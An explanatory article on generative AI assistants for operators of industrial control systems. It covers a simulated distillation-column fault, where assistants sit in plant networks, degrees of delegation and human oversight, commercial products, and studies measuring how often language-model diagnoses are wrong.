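# Generative AI assistants for operators of industrial control systems: safety, trust and failure

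## Control rooms, operators and the place of an AI assistant

Generative AI assistants for industrial operators use large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, to help people run power grids, chemical plants, nuclear plants and water works. An assistant may explain an alarm, suggest which equipment has failed, find the right page of a procedure or recommend what to do next. The operator is the person in the control room who watches the process and intervenes in it, not the company that owns the plant.

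Control rooms are already heavily automated before an AI assistant is added. Their equipment is part of a cyber-physical system, which is any system that joins computing and networks to physical processes. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) gives power grids, transport, robotics and medicine as examples. An industrial control system is a cyber-physical system that runs a production process or a utility. Operational technology (OT) is a broader term for hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. It includes building automation and door locks as well as refinery controls.

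### A column loses its cooling water

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling. Steam heats the mixture at the bottom, and vapour rich in the lighter liquid rises to the top. There, a water-cooled heat exchanger called the condenser turns the vapour back into liquid, which runs into a tank called the reflux drum. Pumps return part of that liquid to the column as reflux, which sharpens the separation, and send the rest away as product. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated such a column fed by a reactor in *OperAItor*, and this example uses their figures.

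The pressure at the top of the column is normally 1.0 bar. A sensor measures it, a controller compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint, and a valve adjusts the flow of cooling water to reduce any difference. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes this arrangement of sensor, controller and actuator as a control loop, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The simulated plant has eight loops, which make up its basic process control system, the ordinary automation that keeps temperatures, pressures, levels and flows at their setpoints.

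Ten minutes into the run, the condenser's cooling drops to a fifth of its normal effectiveness. Vapour now arrives faster than it condenses, so pressure climbs. Less liquid falls into the drum as well, while the pumps go on drawing from it. Two balances describe the trouble:

dP/dt = (V − C) / k

dM/dt = C − R − D

P is the pressure, V the vapour reaching the condenser, C the vapour that condenses and k a constant for how much vapour the space can hold. M is the liquid in the drum, R the reflux and D the product. When less vapour condenses, the pressure rises and the amount of liquid in the drum falls at the same time.

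The pressure controller responds by opening the water valve, which is normally about 60% open. Even with the valve fully open, a condenser at one-fifth effectiveness has only about a third of the cooling capacity it had before the fault. Engineers call a controller in this state saturated. Another loop, which controls the temperature at the top of the column by adjusting the reflux, makes things worse. Rising pressure makes the top hotter, so this loop draws more liquid from the drum, which is already draining.

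The operator monitors the process on a set of screens called the human-machine interface, which shows current values and trends and lets the operator change setpoints. An alarm sounds when a reading crosses a warning limit. The plant has 22 alarms, and their limits are set to be reached before the shutdown limits so that the operator has some time to respond. An alarm shows that a value is out of range but does not identify the cause, and one fault can set off several alarms. Acknowledging an alarm does not change anything in the plant.

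If nobody acts, the safety instrumented system shuts down the plant. This separate system stops equipment when a fixed limit is crossed. The limit for column pressure is 1.35 bar, but the drum reaches its own low limit first, 23.2 minutes into the run and 13.2 minutes after the fault. The safety system then stops the feed, the steam and the flows out of the drum, which engineers call a trip.

A separate safety system is meant to be independent of the control system. In the simulation, the safety logic works from the true state of the process rather than from the control system's readings, so one bad sensor cannot mislead both. Real plants do not always separate the two this fully, and NIST describes integrated designs in which a single device from one vendor may provide both control and safety functions, although the safety functions must still meet their own standard. A safety system can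 also only issue commands, so ordering a jammed valve to open fully will not move it.

The operator has about thirteen minutes to read the alarms, work out the cause, weigh the options and act. The options are to wait or to take a supervisory action, meaning an operator-level command to change a setpoint, cut the production rate, start a standby pump or switch on an auxiliary system such as emergency cooling.

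If the pump drawing product from the drum had failed at minute ten instead, the plant would have tripped at almost the same moment, 22.4 minutes, this time because the drum overfilled. A single command to start the spare pump generally prevents this trip. For the failed condenser, Vyas and Mercangöz tried the permitted actions one at a time and found none that kept the plant within its limits, though they did not rule out combinations. An operator facing that fault may do better to send someone to the cooling-water supply and prepare an orderly shutdown than to keep looking for a command that prevents the trip.

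Detecting a fault is easier than identifying it. In a separate test, a statistical monitor confirmed the loss of cooling within 1.5 minutes. But while a failed pump raises its own alarm, a failing condenser shows only through its effects, and disturbances further upstream can look much the same at first. An assistant could be most useful in identifying the fault, but a confident wrong diagnosis would also do the most harm at this stage, because it would use up the same thirteen minutes.

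### Where the assistant sits

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort an industrial site's computers into levels, from the equipment itself (level 0) up to the company's business networks (levels 4 and 5). In December 2025, nine cyber and security agencies from seven countries used the model to show where AI is being used, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

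| Level | What is there | In the distillation plant | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Pressure sensor, cooling-water valve | Data for training, mainly of predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that moves the valve | Small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The operator's display and alarms | Predictive models that give early warning of equipment faults |
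| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past readings | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Production planning, purchasing | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of plant and office data together |

In this account, predictive models, which estimate a number or category from measurements, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant network.

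A control room assistant spans that division. It is a language model, but it needs fresh readings from the lower levels, and the operator using it works at level 2. The plant must either send data up to the model or run the model at a lower level, closer to the data. Both options add a connection to the plant network that has to be secured, and the agencies prefer designs that send data out without giving the AI standing access to the plant.

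### Language models, retrieval, tools and agents

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts the next fragment of a word well, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. It produces its answer one fragment at a time. Developers usually build some randomness into that step, as CISA and its partners point out, so the same question can produce different answers. The model receives information about the plant only through its prompt, the input that other software fills in for it. It receives a pressure of 1.2 bar as a few characters among thousands. Sometimes it produces a fluent statement that the data do not support, which researchers call a hallucination.

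A model's general training covers little of one plant's valve numbers and shutdown procedures. Retrieval supplies them: before the model answers, a search program finds relevant passages in manuals, procedures and old incident reports and adds them to the prompt. The program can also search sources other than documents. Vyas and Mercangöz built a map of their plant with 680 items and 1,157 links, from which software pulls out the equipment, symptoms and permitted actions near a suspected fault. Retrieval lets an operator check an answer against its source, but the model may depart from that source, and the search may have fetched the procedure for the wrong pump.

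A model uses a tool call to get information that is not in its prompt. It writes a request in a fixed format, say for the level in the reflux drum over the last ten minutes, and ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the prompt. Some tools read data or run a calculation, while others write, for instance by changing a setpoint. For safety, whether a model has tools that write can matter more than how good the model is. A model with read-only tools cannot move a valve itself, though its text can still persuade someone to move one.

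An agent is a language model system that calls tools in a loop. Given the condenser fault, it might read the alarm list, request a trend, form a hypothesis, look up a procedure and request another trend, until it reaches an answer or a stopping rule. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts this with a chatbot, which returns a single output to each query. An agent's user has to follow many intermediate steps that arrive faster than anyone can properly review them. Definitions of "agent" differ. CISA and its partners include the ability to initiate autonomous actions in theirs. One of the scales collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reserves the word for fully autonomous AI, which would exclude most systems now sold as agents. For control rooms, it is more useful to define an agent by the loop and treat permission to act on the plant separately.

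The pressure controller stays in place. Du and Chan describe the language model as a slow supervisor above a fast inner loop. The controller works in milliseconds, while the model revises goals or limits every few seconds or minutes, and its last output stays in force between revisions. An answer that takes τ seconds to produce is based on plant data at least τ seconds old. A reading is stale context if it was true when the model received it but is no longer true when the answer appears. In the condenser case, the drum keeps draining while the model produces its answer. Du and Chan show that control theory has tools for analysing such delays, but report that formal stability proofs are mostly missing for systems with a language model in the loop.

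### Four degrees of delegation

The same model can be given very different amounts of responsibility. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the system's capabilities. In a control room, four degrees of autonomy are worth distinguishing.

The assistant's most modest role is to answer the operator's questions, such as why column pressure is rising while the drum level falls. In a recommending role, it monitors the data and gives a diagnosis and advice without being asked, for example that condenser cooling has probably failed and the operator should consider cutting the feed. The operator may then see the assistant's explanation before forming their own.

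When preparing an action, the assistant also fills in the command, such as a feed rate of 70%, and the operator approves or rejects it. When acting within limits, an agent makes the change itself, inside bounds the owner has set. It might be allowed to change the feed rate between 70% and 100% but have no access to the trip limits. The operator watches and can step in.

A trip also happens without the operator, but it is a form of automation, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) distinguishes from autonomy. Automation follows rules that people wrote in advance, as when a reactor protection system starts at a defined limit. An autonomous system learns from data both when to act and what to do. An engineer can read the rule behind a trip, but nobody can determine in the same way what an agent will do with the feed rate, which is why the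 bounds around it matter so much.

Scales like this have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank proposed for the remote control of undersea vehicles, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. Feng and colleagues name five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. (Their "operator" is a user who directs every action, not a person in a control room.)

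The NRC defines four levels of AI use above "AI not used". At the first, insight, AI assists people in ways that would not affect plant safety or control. At the second, collaboration, AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets and carries out each one. At the third, operation, the machine decides and acts under human oversight, and at the fourth it does so with no human intervention. The levels depend on consequences as well as autonomy, so an assistant that only answers questions could still belong under collaboration if its answers guide safety-relevant actions.

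The NRC's scale has no separate level for preparing commands. A person makes the decision, as in collaboration, but software carries it out. An operator can approve a prepared command with one click, but carrying out a recommendation by hand requires finding the controller, seeing its present value and typing a new one.

"Human in the loop" usually refers to the middle of this range, where a person must review or approve an AI recommendation before it takes effect. This includes assistants that recommend or prepare actions. For assistants that act within limits, practitioners often use "human on the loop" instead, meaning that a person supervises without approving each step.

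The phrase "human in the loop" also has older meanings, which Mitchell and colleagues trace to three fields. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to give responses that become training data. One person at a console can do all three jobs at once. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) takes its industrial version from earlier research: the system puts the data in context and recommends actions, and the operator keeps the final authority to evaluate and execute them.

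Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move towards human on the loop. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to keep people in the loop at first and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. An owner may therefore change the degree of delegation over the life of a plant, perhaps without changing the model.

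### Safety, security and mistakes that move equipment

Functional safety protects people and equipment from physical harm, while cybersecurity protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. A corroded cooling-water pipe is a safety problem that involves no attacker, whereas an intruder who copies the plant's drawings breaches security without immediately hurting anyone. The two overlap if an intruder alters a procedure in a document store and an assistant later retrieves it, because an operator who follows the assistant's advice could cause physical harm in the column. Safety and security can also conflict. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable, which would rule out a login screen that locks the operator out during an alarm.

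A plant keeps running while its operators decide what to do, so when a condenser is failing, slow advice can be as useless as wrong advice. NIST notes that office IT can often tolerate delay and a reboot, whereas in operational technology (OT) a late response may be unacceptable and owners often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Mistakes in office work can also be serious, since an agent can delete files or send money to the wrong account, but a bad draft usually has no effect until somebody uses it.

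Undoing a mistake is harder too. Raising the reflux is normally a reasonable response to a hot column top, but when the condenser is failing, it empties the reflux drum sooner. The operator can restore the setpoint, but that does not bring back the liquid that has already left the drum. Venting gas from a reactor cannot be reversed at all.

Damage can also spread beyond the site. In an example from NIST, a power grid loses the microwave link that carries its control signals. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The resulting imbalance spreads into a wide-area blackout, which can affect refineries, water treatment works and pipelines that depend on the grid.

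## How an assistant turns plant data into advice

Suppose that three minutes after the condenser starts to fail, the operator of the distillation column asks an assistant why the pressure is rising. Other software first has to gather readings, turn them into text for the language model and find the relevant procedures. The model may then call further programs for calculations, and its answer has to reach a screen the operator is watching. Useful information can be lost at each step.

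### From sensors to text

The plant sends readings continuously, and the assistant's software takes a snapshot of the latest value of each measurement and the list of active alarms. For the condenser, this might include a pressure of 1.2 bar, a cooling-water valve at 100% and a drum level well below normal. The snapshot does not show how these values changed over time. A fully open valve suggests lost cooling if the pressure is rising, but if the pressure is falling, the controller may only be recovering from an earlier disturbance. To distinguish between these cases, the assistant needs the trend over the last several minutes and the order in which the alarms came in.

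*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete example of what a model receives. The testbed, at Texas A&M University, imitates a small nuclear reactor with three liquid loops, electric heaters in place of fuel and a motor-driven dummy control rod. An assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answers questions about it. A server samples the temperatures, flows and heater power ten times a second, but the prompt holds only one value for each of the 31 measurements. The paper lists a timestamp among the items the software adds, but the printed prompt has none, so the model had no way to detect an old reading.

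The software then has to turn the sensor readings into text. It starts with a bare list of numbers, such as 26.36, 26.39, 26.39, 26.38, 26.36, and adds units and each sensor's position in the loop. The model depends entirely on these labels to interpret the numbers. If a technician swaps two sensors and nobody updates the labels, the prompt will look orderly but describe the plant incorrectly.

Software may also do simple arithmetic at this stage. In the testbed, it multiplies the heaters' voltage by their current to get their power. The printed prompt lists 35.78 volts, 0.72 amperes and 0.00 kilowatts, although that formula gives about 0.03 kilowatts. The discrepancy is harmless on an idle rig, but in a plant a similar one could be the only sign of a bad sensor, and the prompt doesn't indicate which figure to trust.

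Some suppliers use a separate numerical model to select the data that needs attention before it reaches the assistant. In September 2026 the software company ControlRooms announced a system whose detection models learn the normal pattern of thousands of process variables and look for departures from it before conventional alarms sound. AI agents then help staff troubleshoot. The agents don't have to process thousands of raw readings, but they may never receive a reading that the detection models classed as normal.

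### Finding the right procedure

Next, a search program retrieves text from documents, using the question and the snapshot as search terms. It usually handles documents in short pieces, so it may return step 4 of a procedure without the opening sentence that limits the whole procedure to times when cooling water is available.

In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) illustrate retrieval with a rule that tells grid operators to cut local generation when the voltage stays more than 5% too high for over 60 seconds. Without the 60-second condition, the rule would apply to every brief spike. They recommend filtering passages by attributes such as effective date and voltage level, and using the prompt to require an answer of "insufficient evidence" when the passages do not settle the question.

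Drawings need more preparation because a text search cannot follow a pipe across a diagram. A map of connected equipment, like the one Vyas and Mercangöz built for the distillation plant, can replace the drawing. If the map lacks the link between the condenser and its cooling-water supply, the assistant may not suggest checking the supply.

Out-of-date documents are a more ordinary danger. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025), from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discusses them in some detail. It proposes an assistant for the people who run the Fast Interaction Trigger, a detector that signals to the ALICE experiment when a collision has happened. ALICE cannot collect physics data without it. Staff watch the detector around the clock on an industrial supervisory system and follow written instructions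 when a fault appears. A drop in data quality might come from a passing communication glitch, a wrong setting or broken hardware, and staff have to compare several tools under time pressure to find out which.

In the proposed design, experts approve each document before the assistant can use it and record how long it is valid. When a new procedure replaces an old one, they remove the old one or mark it obsolete. The assistant shows the operator each passage with its document number, version and date. It would run on an isolated network with no internet connection, so CERN would have to host the language model itself. Mermer and colleagues have published a plan but no results, so it is not yet known whether busy experts would keep the documents current.

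### Who does the arithmetic

The operator now asks how long the reflux drum will last if they cut the feed to 70%. A language model can write a figure itself or call a simulator and report the result. This is the main design choice for an assistant that gives numerical advice.

Rojas and colleagues argue for a strict rule: an assistant may report a numerical result only if a trusted tool computed it and the answer then passed a separate check. They write the steps as

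z = T(h)

y = H(x, c, z)

v = V(x, c, z, y)

A tool receives the current state of the task and returns a result. A language model then combines that result with the operator's request and context, such as retrieved documents, to write an answer. A checking program tests whether the result respects physical and operating limits and whether the numbers in the answer match the tool's. If any test fails, the assistant should report the failure and its cause instead of a number.

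The case for the rule is that training a model to predict text does not make it obey physical laws, and a reader cannot tell a computed number from an invented one. Rojas and colleagues gave GPT-4o a textbook problem with three electrical loads. It correctly put their useful power at 900 watts and their total, or apparent, power at 913.2 volt-amperes. It then gave the reactive power, the part that flows back and forth without doing work, as 100 units. By the standard formula, its own two figures imply 154.7:

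√(913.2² − 900²) ≈ 154.7

Newer models have the same trouble with larger problems. On a test grid with 118 connection points, three models from 2026 misjudged the flow on each line by 54 to 99 megawatts on average when they worked without a solver. With a solver, the error was about 0.002 megawatts. Rojas and colleagues point out that the small error is expected, since the solver did the calculation. It shows that the models called the solver properly and copied the results accurately.

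Even with a solver, the model can still make many mistakes, because it chooses which tool to call and what inputs to give it. If it mistakes the failing condenser for a failed product pump, a simulator will calculate the effects of a pump failure very precisely, and the advice will be wrong even though every number in it came from a trusted tool. In another of the tests by Rojas and colleagues, an agent with full access to a grid simulator completely repaired only 17 of 39 simulated faults. For some questions, no trusted tool exists. Rojas and colleagues give the example of forecasting wind power with a language model, where software can check that the forecast is within a possible range but not that it is right.

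### GridMind

In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) describe a prototype they built at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States using the tool-based approach. A user types a request in ordinary language, and one of two agents handles it. One works on optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand and keeps lines and voltages within their limits. The other works on outages, simulating the loss of each line or transformer in turn and calculating whether the rest of the grid could cope.

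Both agents take their numbers from the open-source solver pandapower. The software stores each result in a fixed format with named fields, such as total cost or lowest voltage, so a user can trace a figure in the answer back to its calculation. A log of changes to the grid shows whether an earlier result still holds after a change such as a user raising demand at one point. GridMind worked only on standard test grids, and it belongs to the lowest of the four degrees of delegation, answering questions.

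All six language models that Jin and colleagues tested solved the power flow problem on the 118-point grid every time. Their answers were less consistent when they had to identify the five most critical lines, because the solver calculates the effect of each outage but the model ranks them. Five models listed the same five elements and reported a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini replaced one of the five and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer to settle the difference.

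The paper includes a session from the same grid that does not match these figures. In it, the agent finds no overloaded line in any of 186 outages. It names the same five elements as the majority but ranks them by their effect on voltage. In the session, element "0" is a transformer, though the results table lists it as a line.

In another solution from the session, the generators produce about 374 megawatts less than the demand, a shortfall of roughly 9%. In a working grid, generation plus imports must cover demand and losses. GridMind is designed to test this balance before an agent interprets a result, but the software scored the solution's quality 7.2 out of 10 and let it through. The agent mentioned the imbalance and advised the user to resolve it before relying on fine margins. An operator who read only the headline, that the grid had no overloads, would have missed the reason to doubt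 it.

### Writing the answer

Software can check some of what the model writes. For each number r in the answer and the corresponding tool result z, Rojas and colleagues require that

|r − z| ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance chosen for that quantity, for example 1% for the flow on a line. This catches a miscopied number. It does not catch an omission, because a figure that the model left out has nothing to fail. It also does not test whether the sentence around the number makes sense.

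Lim and colleagues asked their assistant to analyse an idle reactor testbed and forecast what would happen if a user demanded 1.89 kilowatts of electricity. The prompt contained the current readings and a forecast from a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the testbed. The model could not call tools, so the software had already added the forecast to the prompt under the label "expectation".

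GPT-4o copied the numbers correctly. It advised moving the control rod from fully inserted to about 65.91% to bring the heating to roughly 5.33 kilowatts, and it repeated the temperature limits of 80°C for the loops and 200°C for the heaters. But it treated the forecast as a description of how the rig should already be running. It described the cool secondary loop as a sign of inadequate heat transfer and the cold heaters as falling short of their required power. The loop and heaters were cool because nobody had turned up the power yet, and nothing in the readings pointed to a fault. An operator who trusted the answer might have looked for a fault in a heat exchanger that was working properly.

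The twin overestimated the heating power by 6.6%, underestimated the electrical output by 42%, and predicted temperatures 2 to 4 degrees too low. Predicting low temperatures makes an overheating limit look further away than it is, although Lim and colleagues call this bias conservative. The heaters were well below their limit in this case, at about 90°C. The simulation's errors are too large to justify a figure as precise as "65.91%".

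Lim and colleagues also report that the assistant advised moving the rod in 5% steps, waiting 30 seconds after each and holding at 80%. But in the answer they print, the assistant advises only adjusting the rod gradually. Without a step size or waiting time, the operator has to decide how fast to move the rod, and a supervisor has no specific steps to check.

### Reaching the operator

Rojas and colleagues measure the wait for a checked answer by adding up the time the model, the tool and the checking take in every round of tool use. Their agent for scheduling electric car charging needed about 30 seconds for a problem that the solver alone finished in less than a second. Jin and colleagues recorded 25 to 93 seconds for the outage analysis, depending on the model. In the condenser case, a 93-second answer uses more than a tenth of the time between the fault and the trip.

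The display can make up for some of this. The testbed's dashboard puts live readings on the left, the twin's forecast on the right and the assistant's answer underneath, so an operator can compare the three. But a panel with room for only a few lines may show the recommendation and leave out the source, the time of the snapshot and the warning about bad data.

An assistant can also prepare actions for the operator to confirm. The CERN assistant would begin with read-only access, raising alerts and recommending what to do. A separate classifier would label each incident as information, warning or critical, and the language model could not change the label. Mermer and colleagues plan to add "Quick Commands" later. These are procedures that experts have approved in advance with fixed bounds, such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards. The assistant would propose a command, explain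 why and show the low-level operations it involves. The operator would have to confirm it, and ordinary software would block it if the detector was in the wrong state.

### Products on sale and in use

Honeywell, a large maker of industrial control systems, launched its Experion Operations Assistant in March 2026. According to Payne (2026), in *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant*, it forecasts trouble from past and live data and uses language models to analyse a site's data and advise the staff. It warns operators without being asked and leaves the response to them, which puts it in the recommending role. Honeywell says that in pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies the assistant predicted alarm incidents five to ten minutes ahead on average, a figure repeated in Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026).

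In an earlier announcement, Honeywell (2025) described one of those pilots, at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas. It reported that the assistant forecast five potential events on a delayed coking unit, which breaks down heavy oil residue, an average of 12 minutes before an alarm.

Several extra minutes would be valuable to an operator with only thirteen to spare. But the figures are Honeywell's own, and the company gives no count of false warnings or missed events. Operators would find an assistant very useful if five of its six warnings were correct, but would learn to ignore it if only five in five hundred were. False warnings are also hard to count, because when an operator acts on a forecast and no alarm follows, the action may have prevented the alarm or the alarm may never have been coming. Neither Payne nor Automation World explains the product's main design choice, which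 is whether the language model makes the forecast or only puts another model's forecast into words.

Emerson, whose Ovation control systems run power stations, is more explicit about where the AI sits. Its *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* places the AI in a layer alongside the control system and outside the control loop, often on computers at the site. Emerson's Virtual Advisor answers questions, suggests likely causes and recommends corrective actions. The company is now adding agents for particular jobs such as start-up, shutdown and alarm management. It promises "full human oversight" of these agents, which could range from approving each command to watching a screen.

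Other products go beyond advice. In June 2026 Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a control system platform that makes "recommendations and automated decisions". If the owner sets bounds on those decisions, the platform is acting within limits. Its first user is the petrochemical group Borouge International, after a trial at its complex in Ruwais in the United Arab Emirates. Borouge said in January 2026 that the trial ran in live production and indicated potential for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. These are projections, not measured gains, and Borouge does not say whether a language model makes any of the automated decisions.

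In October the company, now called Honeywell Technologies, added Forge Cognition, mainly for buildings and campuses. According to Honeywell Technologies (2026), customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override it at any time. Customers can therefore change how much they delegate to it without buying a different product. A version for refineries, Forge Plant Cognition, is launching first at Dangote's refinery in Lekki, Nigeria. It pairs agents that interpret operating data with what the company calls "trusted calculations and physics-based models", a division of labour much like the one Rojas and colleagues recommend. The company estimates, but does not guarantee, a benefit of more than $60 million a year before installation costs.

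AI can also act on a plant without a language model. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, agents from the Japanese company Yokogawa control part of the process that removes acidic gases. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring good results. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, introduced them one subsection at a time and left the plant's safety interlocks intact, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. Preliminary results show reductions of 10 to 15% in steam and chemical solvent use and about 5% in electricity use. The agents act within limits, but they produce only control moves, so an operator cannot use them to find out why, for example, the pressure is rising.

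## How often the advice is wrong, and in what ways

A single bad answer, such as the Texas assistant's report of poor heat transfer in an idle rig, shows that an error can happen but not how often to expect one. To measure the error rate, researchers test models on many cases with known answers. Many plants already have a numerical tool that classifies faults, so an owner needs to know both how often the assistant is right and how often the tool is right on its own.

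### Seven models and a specialist

In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (October 2026) made this comparison on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a test problem since 1993. The main test used 150 runs that Kim had set aside during development. The plant ran normally in 25 of them, and the other 125 were divided equally among five faults: a change in feed composition, the loss of one feed, a change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, a slow drift in the reaction, and a sticking valve on the condenser's cooling water.

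The seven models were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8. For each run, a model received a description of the plant and a text summary of 52 process variables, which showed how far each variable was from its normal value and whether it was drifting. The model then had to pick one of the six conditions.

Kim gave each case to each model three times. The first prompt contained only the summary. The second was identical, because a model's answer can change even when the prompt doesn't, and Kim needed to separate such changes from the effect of advice. The third added one line with the diagnosis of a specialist classifier, a simple statistical model trained on 300 other runs. The line gave no indication of the classifier's accuracy.

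On average, the models were right in 64.67% of cases alone and in 77.43% when given the specialist's diagnosis. The specialist alone was right in 83.33%, which is 5.9 percentage points more than the models with its diagnosis (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0), so the plant would have done better to use the specialist without the language model. A perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either the specialist or the unaided model has it, would have been right in 92.76%.

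### Where the accuracy went

Seven models and 150 runs give 1,050 judgments, which Kim's counts divide as follows.

| Before the models saw the specialist's diagnosis | Judgments | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Only the specialist right | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Only the model right | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 76 | 3 | 73 |
| Total | 1,050 | 813 | 237 |

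The models had 295 chances to be corrected and missed 140 of them. They had 99 chances to be misled and were misled in 15. Compared with using the specialist alone, the combination fixed 87 of the specialist's errors (84 + 3) but overturned 149 of its correct answers (140 + 9):

(87 − 149) / 1,050 ≈ −5.9%

This is how a language model can lower the accuracy of a good tool. It can improve on the tool only by disagreeing when the tool is wrong. A better tool leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that the model can wrongly overturn. The specialist alone was right about three times as often as the model alone. With the rest of the table unchanged, the models could have missed 78 corrections and still matched the specialist.

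The specialist raised false alarms more often than the models but was better at identifying real faults. It raised false alarms on 14 of the 25 normal runs (56%). The models did so in about 5% of their judgments when working alone and 10% when combined with the specialist's diagnosis. On runs with a real fault, Kim's counts imply that the specialist named the right one 91% of the time, the combination 75% and the models alone 59%. An owner troubled mainly by false alarms might therefore prefer the combination despite its lower overall score.

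The 92.76% figure should be interpreted cautiously for the same reason. Of the 99 cases in which only the model was right, 94 were normal runs on which the specialist classifier had raised a false alarm, so most of the possible gain came from one weakness in one classifier. Kim also chose this classifier partly because it disagreed with the models often enough to study. The possible gain might be smaller with a different tool.

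The averages also conceal very different ways of treating advice:

| Model (October 2026) | Right alone | Right with the specialist's diagnosis | Corrections accepted | Own right answers kept when the specialist was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
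| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |

Claude Sonnet 5 went from the lowest score to the highest, one run better than the specialist. It did this mostly by copying the specialist, including its false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 already matched the specialist's accuracy, and none of the 15 available corrections changed its answer. No model was good at both accepting the specialist's corrections and resisting its errors.

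### Remedies

Kim first told the models that both sources could be wrong and that they should not automatically defer to either. They were then misled 6 times instead of 15, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161, and accuracy was 76.1%, no better than before. Kim then also showed each model its own earlier diagnosis. The models were no longer misled, but they missed 215 of the 295 corrections, and accuracy fell to 72.2%. Both changes made the models reject more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

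Using a random forest as the specialist made little difference. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was 84.0% accurate, and the combination was still 5.7 points behind.

The main test used a low reasoning setting, so Kim repeated it at a high setting with Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Their accuracy rose by 5.2 points unaided but by only 2.2 points with the specialist's diagnosis, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Their accuracy with the diagnosis was still 4.2 points below that of the better single source, though this gap is also uncertain because the repeat covered only four models.

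Better evidence helped more, at least in one setting. Kim gave the same seven models basic and fuller summaries of vibration data from damaged bearings, each followed by deliberately wrong advice. The basic summary described how the vibration was spread across frequencies. The fuller one added the frequencies at which damage to each part of the bearing should appear, calculated from the bearing's shape and speed. Among cases the models had diagnosed correctly from both summaries, the wrong advice overturned 34% of diagnoses with the basic summary and 10% with the fuller one, after allowing for answers that would have changed anyway.

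Rearranging the Tennessee Eastman measurements by plant section had no such benefit. On another set of bearings, the fuller summaries reduced missed faults from 48.3% to 0.6% but increased false alarms on healthy bearings from 26.1% to 87.5%.

Kim's setup may have made the models too dismissive of the specialist. The prompt labelled the specialist's diagnosis "not itself physical evidence", and the models had no record of its past accuracy to weigh against that label. They also could not call a tool or ask for a trend. A well-built assistant could have that record and both abilities, and might do better, but its owner would have to test it against the specialist alone to find out.

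### Keeping the same plant running

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, August 2026) reports a more favourable result for language models on the same simulated plant. Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, connected models to the running simulation and let them act on it. When an alarm sounded, software calculated the trends, the margin to each limit and the time left before the plant would reach it. The model could try an action in a simulator, then choose from a permitted list of actions, such as changing a setpoint or switching on protective controls that engineers had already designed.

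Claude Sonnet 5, at a high reasoning setting, kept the plant within its limits in all 39 test episodes, each lasting 48 simulated hours. With only its basic controls, the plant tripped in 15. Alhazmi got the same result for the model after removing the software that checked its actions, so the checks do not explain its success.

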